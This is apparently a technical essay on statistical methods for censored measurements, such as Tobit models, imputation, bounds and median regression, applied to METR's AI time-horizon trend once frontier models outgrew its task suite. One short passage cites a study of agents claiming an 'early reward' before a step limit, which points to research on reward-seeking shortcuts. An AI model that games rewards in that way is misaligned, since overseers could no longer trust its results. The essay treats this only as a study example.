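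A simpler method than the Tobit model is to fit the measured values by least squares while requiring the line to be at or above the ceiling at every censored model's date. Fu and Narasimhan, in *Censored Regression*, show that this takes one extra line of code. In the example, the line through the seven measured models already passes above 8 hours at the last two dates, so the slope stays at 3.00. But the constraint can overcorrect when a model exceeds the ceiling by chance. A model released at 1.5 years, where the true line is at 5.7 hours, has a 16% chance of doing so. If it did, the constraint would push the line up to at least 8 hours at that date, while a Tobit fit could keep the line lower and attribute the result partly to noise.

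### Likelihoods for agent runs and task lengths

The same idea works for agents that reach a step limit. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated the chance that an agent claims the early reward at each step, given that it hasn't done so yet, using an ordinary logistic regression with one row of data per agent and step. An agent that never claims the reward in 20 steps contributes 20 rows marked "no claim", so no one has to guess when it would have claimed it. If the chance of claiming is 1% at every step, those rows have a combined probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82%, which is the probability of not claiming the reward by step 20.

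When the bound is on an explanatory variable, such as human task length, the likelihood has to average over the lengths the task could have. For one agent run on a task known to take people more than c hours, the probability of success is

∫ from c to ∞ of p(t) f(t) dt / ∫ from c to ∞ of f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the success curve and f(t) is the distribution of task lengths. Take the earlier task that was equally likely to take people 8 or 128 hours. The likelihood uses the average chance of success, 18%, whereas imputing the average logarithm gave 11%. This removes the bias that imputation causes with a logistic curve, but the analyst still has to supply f, including its tail beyond the bound.

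### Multiple imputation

An analyst may still want a completed dataset, perhaps to use software that can't handle bounds. Multiple imputation fills in random draws instead of averages and does so many times. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a plausible trend line, to reflect the uncertainty about the line itself.
2. Draw a value for each censored model from the part of the normal distribution above the ceiling, centred on that line.
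3. Fit a regression to the completed data and record the slope and its variance.

Rubin's rules, which *Comparison of methods for handling covariate missingness in propensity score estimation* sets out, combine the m rounds. The estimate is the average slope, and its variance is

W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where W is the average variance reported within each round and B is the variance of the slopes between rounds. W measures the uncertainty there would be if the filled-in values were real. B adds the uncertainty that comes from not knowing them.

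For the nine releases, with many rounds, W is 0.067 and B is 0.044. W alone would give a standard error of 0.26, and adding B raises it to 0.33. The average slope is 3.14, with an interval of 2.49 to 3.79. This nearly matches the interval from the censored likelihood, as expected, because both methods use the same inputs and assumptions.

*How to deal with non-detectable and outlying values in biomarker research* favors multiple over single imputation because it gives better standard errors, but notes that the draws still depend on an assumed distribution. Multiple imputation therefore corrects the false precision of filling in conditional means, but not a wrong assumption about the tail or the trend. In the example, the draws for the last release average 19 hours, and about 12% of them exceed 32 hours. If growth had accelerated after 1.5 years and the model's true horizon were 32 hours,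 the draws would be the same because the data would be the same. This error is easy to overlook because the spread of the draws seems to reflect the analyst's uncertainty accurately.

A common mistake is to skip the first step and use the same line in every round, which makes both B and the standard error too small.

### Fitting tasks, models and the trend together

METR reduces each model's task results to a horizon before fitting the trend, and the horizon is what becomes a bound. A joint model avoids this step by going back to the task results. In a simple version, the chance that model m solves task i is

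σ(s(θₘ − dᵢ)),

with θₘ = a + b × (release date) + a random deviation, and dᵢ = f(log human time) + a random deviation.

Here θₘ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the task's difficulty, s is the slope of the success curve and f converts human time into difficulty. One fit estimates all of them. The likelihood uses each model's individual successes and failures, so a model that passes nearly everything doesn't need an imputed score. Nguyen and Fithian fit abilities and difficulties to METR's data in this way but leave out release dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) includes the trend over release dates in the statistical model.

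The joint model needs results on individual tasks and enough overlap in the tests that different AI models took. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a related model for benchmark scores and links old tests to new ones through AI models tested over several years. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, has scores on 17 items spanning 2024 to 2026.

A growing supply of tests can outweigh the effect of ceilings. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost for a given quality, estimated capability for 757 models with known release dates. The median standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth to 0.084 in the most capable, largely because models with smaller errors had more scores. The researchers had expected the estimates to be least precise for the best models. By their measure, only three benchmarks had saturated.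 However, the standard errors assume that the fitted statistical model is right, so they don't cover errors such as an unrecognised ceiling.

Joint fitting can't determine the ability of a model that solves every task. Suppose the last of the nine releases passes ten 8-hour tasks, once each, and its success curve is p = h / (h + t).

| True horizon h | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.1% |
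| 16 hours | 1.7% |
| 64 hours | 31% |
| 256 hours | 74% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

These results alone give an infinite estimate, as a perfect benchmark score does, but in a joint model the trend keeps the estimate finite. If the trend line is at 16 hours on the model's release date, with a scatter of 0.5, the most likely horizon is 22 hours. If the line is at 64 hours, the same ten successes give 72 hours, so the estimate mostly reflects the line. For the nine releases, two models that passed every task would therefore add about as much to a joint fit as they do to the censored likelihood, and the doubling time should again be close to 3.9 months. The analyst would learn much more from a few failures on hard tasks.

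The uncertainty is just as lopsided in real data. AISI reports large upper error bars for the cybersecurity horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which solved nearly all of the longest tasks. It notes that its tasks are too short to show how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

The task side has a similar gap. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the data fix the difficulty scale only up to stretching and shifting, and that difficulty may rise unusually fast or slowly with human time beyond METR's current tasks. A joint fit can't convert a higher ability into hours for longer tasks without assuming a shape for f. Difficulty is also hard to estimate for tasks that no model solves. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because most scores on them were on the flat part of the curve near zero.

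AI results can help estimate missing human times within the tested range. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulties from AI results on several benchmarks and related them to METR's human times, with an R² of 0.81. It then used this relationship to estimate lengths for tasks without exact timings, including those in SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. An analyst could do the same for a task that every contractor failed, but using those lengths to measure the same models' horizons would be partly circular.

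Dropping the questions that all the best models get right can bias comparisons with new models, because it selects questions by their outcomes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) fits an item response model to all the questions, then sets aside those that its three most capable reference models all answered correctly. It estimates capability from the rest, keeping the question parameters fixed. Suppose the three models each have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, independently. All three will be right on 73% of the questions, and on the remaining 27%, each will be right only 63% of the time. A new model of equal ability, which played no part in the selection, would still score 90% on those remaining questions and look much better than the other three. Real questions vary in difficulty, which should make the effect smaller. A joint fit that keeps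 every question avoids this bias.

### Bounds on the slope

Every method so far assumes something about the values above the ceiling. The analyst can instead report every slope that the bounds allow. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) gives the general formula for an outcome known only to lie in an interval. The slope formula given earlier implies that raising the value of a model released after the average date increases the slope, and raising the value of an earlier model decreases it. To find the lowest possible slope, the analyst gives later models their lowest possible values and earlier models their highest, then does the opposite to find the highest slope.

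In the example, both censored models came after the average date, so entering 8 hours for each gives the lowest slope, 2.68 doublings a year. The doubling time is therefore at most 4.5 months. The slope has no upper limit because the two horizons have none. If the analyst assumes that neither horizon exceeds 64 hours, the highest slope is 4.08 doublings a year and the doubling time is between 2.9 and 4.5 months.

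Recording the ceiling as a measurement therefore gives a valid limit on the slope, even though it earlier looked like the worst of the simple treatments. Presenting that limit as an estimate of the slope is a mistake.

The range is calculated from the measured values, the release dates, and a lower and upper limit for each censored model. It describes the line that least squares would have given for these nine models with a better test, so calculating it requires no assumptions about the scatter or the shape of the true trend. The range doesn't account for chance, so it is not a confidence interval. Allowing for chance in the same way as before would lower the bottom of the range to about 2.2 doublings a year.

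Bounds can become useless when censoring is widespread. If releases continued under the same ceiling until most models exceeded it, some censored models would have been released before the average release date. Their unknown values could lower the slope without limit, so it would have no lower bound either. Molinari recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. For a capability trend, this would show that the lower limit comes from the data, while the upper limit comes from an assumed cap or an assumed straight line.

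*Partial Identification and Inference in Duration Models with Endogenous Censoring* (2021) compares the ranks of outcomes to derive bounds for cases where the censoring may be informative. A model known to exceed 8 hours ranks above one measured at 3 hours, however far above 8 hours it is. These comparisons don't depend on the scale used to measure capability. But with release date as the only explanatory variable, they can show only that newer models tend to be better, not how quickly they improve.

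Bounds are harder to obtain when the explanatory variable, such as human task length, is known only to lie within an interval. The simple result Molinari describes requires the average outcome to move in only one direction as that variable increases. It also requires that the interval's endpoints give no further information about the outcome once the variable's true value is known. Informative censoring can violate this second condition.

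### Median-based regression

A ceiling affects medians less than means. If three models have horizons of 2, 5 and 50 hours, an eight-hour ceiling lowers the mean but leaves the median at 5. The median of the recorded values is always the true median or the ceiling, whichever is lower.

James Powell used this fact in 1984 to build a regression for censored data, which *Censored linear model in high dimensions* (2014) gives for a lower limit. For an upper limit c, the analyst chooses the a and b that minimise

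Σ |Yᵢ − min(c, a + bxᵢ)|,

entering c as the value of each censored model. If the line is above the ceiling on that model's release date, the model adds nothing to the sum.

This method uses the same inputs as the Tobit model, but its key assumption is weaker: at each date, half of all possible models lie above the line and half below. The scatter can be skewed or heavy-tailed, and its size can change over time. The Tobit model can give a biased slope in any of these cases.

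For the nine releases, the method gives 2.60 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 months. The lower figure could be due to chance. If the scatter is normal, the standard error is about 0.47, compared with 0.33 for the censored likelihood, and the 95% interval for the doubling time is 3.4 to 7.2 months.

The median-based slope is less precise, but it is also less sensitive to outliers. If the seventh release had been a small, cheap model with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 4.8 hours, the median-based slope would stay at exactly 2.60, because the model was already below the line and only its side of the line matters. The Tobit slope, with the scatter still fixed at 0.5, would fall from 3.12 to 2.40.

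Not all methods that drop the normal assumption have this protection. *M-Estimation in Censored Regression Model under Endogeneity* (2026) compared several in simulations, including symmetrically censored least squares, which trims the uncensored tail to match the censored one and so needs symmetric errors but not normal ones. This method was the most accurate with normal errors but became much less accurate with Cauchy errors, which are symmetric but have tails so heavy that the mean doesn't exist.

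The median-based method fails when the line is above the ceiling at most release dates, because few models are left to determine the slope. It also can't reveal an acceleration above the ceiling, since every line that passes above the censored models fits them equally well. If developers start releasing more small models alongside their flagships, the median can slow down even though the frontier doesn't.

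### The methods compared

The true doubling time in the example is 4.0 months. The intervals below assume a scatter of 0.5, except the one that regression software would report after conditional-mean imputation.

| Method | Input for a censored model | Key assumption | Main failure | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-mean imputation, repeated | Average value above the ceiling | Straight line, normal scatter | Interval too narrow | 3.9 (3.4 to 4.5) |
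| Censored likelihood (Tobit) | The bound | Straight line, normal scatter | Outliers, wrong ceiling, few measured models | 3.9 (3.2 to 4.8) |
| Multiple imputation | Random draws above the ceiling | Straight line, normal scatter | Wrong tail or trend | 3.8 (3.2 to 4.8) |
| Joint item-level model | Results on each task | Shape of the success curve and the trend | Models that solve every task | About 3.9, depending on task results |
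| Bounds on the slope | Lowest and highest possible values | None, or a cap on the horizon | No upper limit on the slope without a cap | At most 4.5, or 2.9 to 4.5 with a 64-hour cap (range, not an interval) |
| Median-based regression | The bound | Straight line for the median | Line above the ceiling at most dates | 4.6 (3.4 to 7.2) |

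## The time-horizon trend when the long tasks ran out

The nine releases are fictional, but METR's chart reached its ceiling in much the same way in early 2026. At the start of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on the chart, at about five hours. In January, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Growth seemed to have sped up, so Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

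Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and was nearly saturated. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

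METR had tried to prevent this problem by enlarging the suite in January. According to its announcement of the new suite, the change cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a few weeks later, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate.

The interval for Mythos Preview starts well below 16 hours, so "at least 16" is a weaker statement than an ordinary censored observation, where the true value is known to exceed the limit. A Tobit fit that enters 16 hours as a hard lower bound rules out 10 hours, although METR's own interval does not.

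### A ceiling that sets in gradually

METR's logistic curve gives a finite horizon for any model that fails some of the tasks, even if that horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks. One could call this soft censoring, because as models improve, the estimate depends less on their results on long tasks and more on the assumed shape of the curve, with no fixed point at which a model goes from measured to unmeasured.

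To see how this happens, rearrange METR's formula. If a model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t, its horizon is

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose the longest tasks with reliable results take people eight hours. The next table shows the horizon for several success rates on those tasks, assuming a steep, medium or shallow curve.

| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | Horizon, β = 1.5 | Horizon, β = 1 | Horizon, β = 0.6 |
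|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 60% | 10 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| 70% | 14 hours | 19 hours | 33 hours |
| 80% | 20 hours | 32 hours | 81 hours |
| 90% | 35 hours | 72 hours | 311 hours |

The slope of the fitted curve doesn't affect the estimated time horizon of a model that solves half of the eight-hour tasks, but it changes the estimate ninefold for a model that solves 90% of them. The fit estimates the slope from all of the model's results, most of which come from much shorter tasks.

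This also helps explain why the intervals extend so far upwards. METR calculates them by resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. Some draws leave out several of the hard tasks that the model failed, and the fitted curve then crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. Draws with extra failures lower the horizon, but only into a range where many other results constrain it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on LessWrong, criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, which hid the side with the most uncertainty. The same post attributes the width to the shortage of long tasks, since a model's horizon depends most on the tasks it solves about half the time.

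Running the same few tasks more often adds limited information because the results for each task tend to agree. METR launches six runs per task, so five tasks give 30 results. If those results were independent, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. But Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. If runs on a task always agreed, 30 results would give no more information than five, and the margin of error would be 44 points.

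### METR's tests of its own curve

In March 2026, METR examined how much its time-horizon estimates depend on choices in the analysis. It focused on Opus 4.6, the model whose estimated horizon was then closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

The first problem was a mistake in the software, which until 3 March subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it maximised and so made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. METR found that correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. The penalty had made the horizons of weak models too short, so the mistake changed the slope of the trend as well as its level. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time.

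In another test, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The resulting hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12.

The logistic curve causes this. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, it gives a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, perhaps for silly reasons, and each failure lowers the log-likelihood almost ten times as much as a failure on a 12-hour task. The fit therefore flattens the curve. METR's figures for the 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 for the real data and about 0.9 once the short-task failures are removed.

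Both curves are consistent with what METR could observe. At eight hours, the first gives a success rate of 56% and the second 53%. At 30 hours, the length of the suite's longest tasks, the rates are 37% and 25%, but the suite has too few tasks that long to distinguish them. The three-hour difference between the curves' horizons comes from failures on tasks that take people a few minutes.

METR also fitted about ten other curves to the same results. Some had thicker tails, some allowed a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others smoothed the success rates without assuming a formula. Across these curves, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The horizons for most other models varied less.

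METR tested each of these curves by refitting it without a given family of tasks and checking its predictions for that family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. With that curve, METR reports a horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes for Opus 4.6 after a 6% correction for noise, which implies about 8.4 hours before the correction. The 8.4-hour estimate is half a doubling below the official figure, and there is a good case for preferring it. However, METR could only check predictions for tasks of up to 30 hours.

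The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those 34 tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The large drop for Opus 4.6 came mainly from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%.

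A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems. Either way, a few tasks moved the last measured point by almost three quarters of a doubling.

Nearly all of these alternatives lower the newest horizon estimates, but the results stay within the published interval. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them, as the LessWrong reanalysis found. METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

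### Better curves below the ceiling

If the estimate comes from the assumed shape, a better shape should improve it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend but never turns downwards. All 26 AIs share the same spline, so all their results help to determine it. Their second version is an item response model that also allows for similarities between tasks in the same family.

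They compared both with the shared-slope logistic curve on families of tasks left out of the fit. The new models had better average scores on all 12 measures. The gain came largely from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the logistic curve slopes through a range of tasks that are about equally hard for AI. For the strongest AIs, the three fitted curves nearly coincide.

The agreement among the three versions is weak support for the estimates at the top of the chart, because all three assume that success falls with difficulty at the same rate for every AI. The comparison therefore leaves out the choice between a shared slope and separate slopes, which accounts for much of METR's 1.5-fold spread. Beyond the longest tasks, there is also no data that could separate the three curves.

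The item response model gives each AI an ability score that doesn't need converting into hours. After a simple rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. An analyst could therefore extend the censored trend in units of ability without deciding how difficult a 100-hour task is. This works only for AIs that still fail some of the tasks.

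Uncertainty about the top points also makes the shape of the trend uncertain. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted far better than a linear or hyperbolic one for models released up to March 2025. In a joint analysis, Moss found four growth curves that fit about equally well and then diverge.

For example, suppose that x years after the first model, one trend has added 3x doublings of the time horizon and another has added 2.5x + 0.25x². Both reach six doublings after two years, and until then they are never more than a quarter of a doubling apart, which is less than the scatter of individual models. After four years, the second trend gives a time horizon four times as long as the first. Measurements from the third year would soon distinguish the two trends, but a ceiling would prevent those measurements.

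### What analysts did with "at least 16 hours"

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, together with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. Others wanted a number.

Some people had estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon before METR published its result. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared METR's horizons with general capability scores from other tests. The two were very closely related across 14 recent reasoning models (R² = 0.977), and this relationship implied a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview. As a lower estimate, it suggested that the horizon probably exceeds 40 hours, because Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours.

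Both figures use the model's results elsewhere to impute a value that METR couldn't measure, and they differ by a factor of more than five. The bound supports Donahue's figure only in that 16 is the lowest number that satisfies it. The 87-hour figure lies above METR's interval, but the top of that interval also depends on the curve, so this isn't strong evidence against it. Three tasks are very few to base a 40-hour minimum on.

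To see how much the choice matters for the trend, suppose 15 frontier models were released at even intervals over two and a quarter years, ending with Mythos Preview. The time horizons of the first 14 lie on a trend line that doubles every 89 days and would reach 16 hours on the date of the last release.

| Value entered for Mythos Preview | Source of the value | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model dropped | 89 days |
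| 16 hours | Bound treated as a measurement | 89 days |
| 21 hours | Conditional mean above 16 hours, with a scatter of half a doubling | 88 days |
| 55 hours | Upper end of METR's interval | 83 days |
| 87 hours | *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 81 days |

With 14 measured models in the fit, even a fivefold difference in the last value changes the doubling time by only eight days. The difference matters far more when extrapolating from the last point. At 89 days per doubling, a model starting at 16 hours would take ten months to reach a working month of 167 hours, while one starting at 87 hours would take less than three months.

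As the gap in METR's measurements grew, people more often filled it with values from other tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticises charts that convert scores on Epoch's capability index into METR-style horizons. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

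This comparison mixes error in the conversion with differences between the tasks. Internal work is messier than METR's tasks, so horizons measured on it would probably be shorter even if the conversion were perfect. Naam's ratios are a good reason not to read a converted horizon as the length of job one can hand to a model, but they are much weaker evidence about whether METR's suite would have given the same number if it had included enough long tasks.

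### Leaving out the models above 16 hours

METR leaves estimates above 16 hours out of the trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows the same rule. The rule is sensible because a 40-hour estimate from a suite with hardly any 40-hour tasks mostly reflects the slope of the fitted curve, yet ordinary least squares would give it as much weight as any other horizon.

The rule selects on the outcome. Dropping models because they did well makes a trend too shallow, as in the earlier example, and estimation error adds to the bias. METR's interval for Mythos Preview corresponds to a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. Suppose a model's true horizon is exactly 16 hours and METR's estimate has that much error. Half the time, the estimate is above 16 hours and the analyst drops it. Otherwise the analyst keeps it, and it is typically about 11 hours. The estimates that remain near the limit are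 therefore too low on average, even though the original estimates were unbiased on the logarithmic scale.

With one model above the limit, the rule distorts the trend only slightly, as the table shows. The distortion would grow if an analyst kept applying the rule to the same suite for another year. The only new models in the regression would be weak ones and those with unluckily low estimates, so the trend would bend towards a plateau at 16 hours. A cutoff by release date avoids this, provided the analyst doesn't choose the date by looking at the results. A censored likelihood also avoids it, and ideally it would allow for the error in the bound itself.

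Models can also be missing from the data before any analyst applies a rule. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. After Mythos Preview in May, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. It attributes such gaps to its limited capacity. But if a model is too capable for the suite, METR may have no estimate it can stand behind, and the published data will then have no row for that model. That would be truncation, which is harder to correct than a row that reads "at least 16 hours".

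By June, METR was instead looking for an upper limit on what new models could do. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) describes running Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in the hope of finding such a limit quickly, but METR couldn't find one with those tasks. An upper limit is more useful for a safety assessment than a lower one because it can show that a model falls short of some dangerous ability.

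METR did find that Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model it had tested had solved. A direct comparison on hard tasks can rank two models even when neither has a reliable time-horizon estimate. METR also called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, based partly on a little additional evidence from Anthropic. Because the tasks set no upper limit on the size of the advance, the results were also consistent with a much larger one.

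### The November update as a test

A better way to deal with a censored measurement is to measure again with longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

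That rate is about 110 days per doubling, or tenfold growth in a year. It lies between METR's two January estimates, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Because the estimated doubling time depends so much on the starting year, the new figure doesn't show that growth slowed after January. It does rule out the plateau that an analyst would have seen by entering 16 hours for every new model.

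The old long-run trend was too slow. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings. At the original rate of 212 days per doubling, a model would have reached 40 hours in February 2027, but GPT-6 Astra was already available in September 2026. Cotra's January forecast had put 40 hours at the 80th percentile for the end of the year.

A new estimate for Mythos Preview on the longer tasks would directly test the 16-hour bound. GPT-6 Astra allows an indirect test. If it came out between the start of July and the start of September with a horizon of 40 hours, counting back at 3.6 months per doubling gives between 16 and 23 hours for a model released in early April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The conditional mean of 21 hours in the table above is in that range.

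This is only mildly encouraging for imputation, because both numbers assume that Mythos Preview was a typical frontier model for its date, and many people thought it was exceptional. In May the missing value lay beyond the end of the data, so estimating it meant extending the trend line. Now that a later model has been measured, an analyst can interpolate between two measured points, which is much safer.

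The 87-hour estimate for Mythos Preview now looks too high. If it were right, GPT-6 Astra would have less than half the horizon of a model announced months earlier. That could happen if Mythos Preview was far ahead of its competitors, or if a given horizon is harder to reach on the new suite than on the old one, but an overestimate is the simpler explanation.

Comparing hours across the two suites is risky in any case, because several things can change at once when METR revises its method. Earlier revisions give some idea of their effects:

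- New tasks had the largest known effect on the trend, when the January enlargement shortened the doubling time.
- Changes in the fitting mostly affect the ends of the trend, as the March correction did.
- New scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, can make recent models look better. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. If newer scaffolds are better and METR doesn't rerun the older models with them, some of the improvement will appear as growth in the models' capability.

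A single doubling time can't separate these effects. Running the same models on both suites with the same scaffold would show the effect of the new tasks, and refitting the old results with the new method would show the effect of the change in fitting.

The longer suite must have a ceiling too. At 3.6 months per doubling, making tasks four times as long delays reaching it by about seven months. Timing people on such long tasks is also very expensive. Four people attempting a 160-hour task would do 640 hours of skilled work, compared with 32 hours for an eight-hour task. METR will therefore have to rely on estimates for many of the longest tasks, with the upward bias described earlier.

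Some of the new open-ended tasks have the opposite problem. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. When every model scores zero, the true values lie below what the test can register, so the results are left-censored. They give an upper limit on this kind of judgment but don't show how fast it is improving, because a model could improve a good deal and still score zero.
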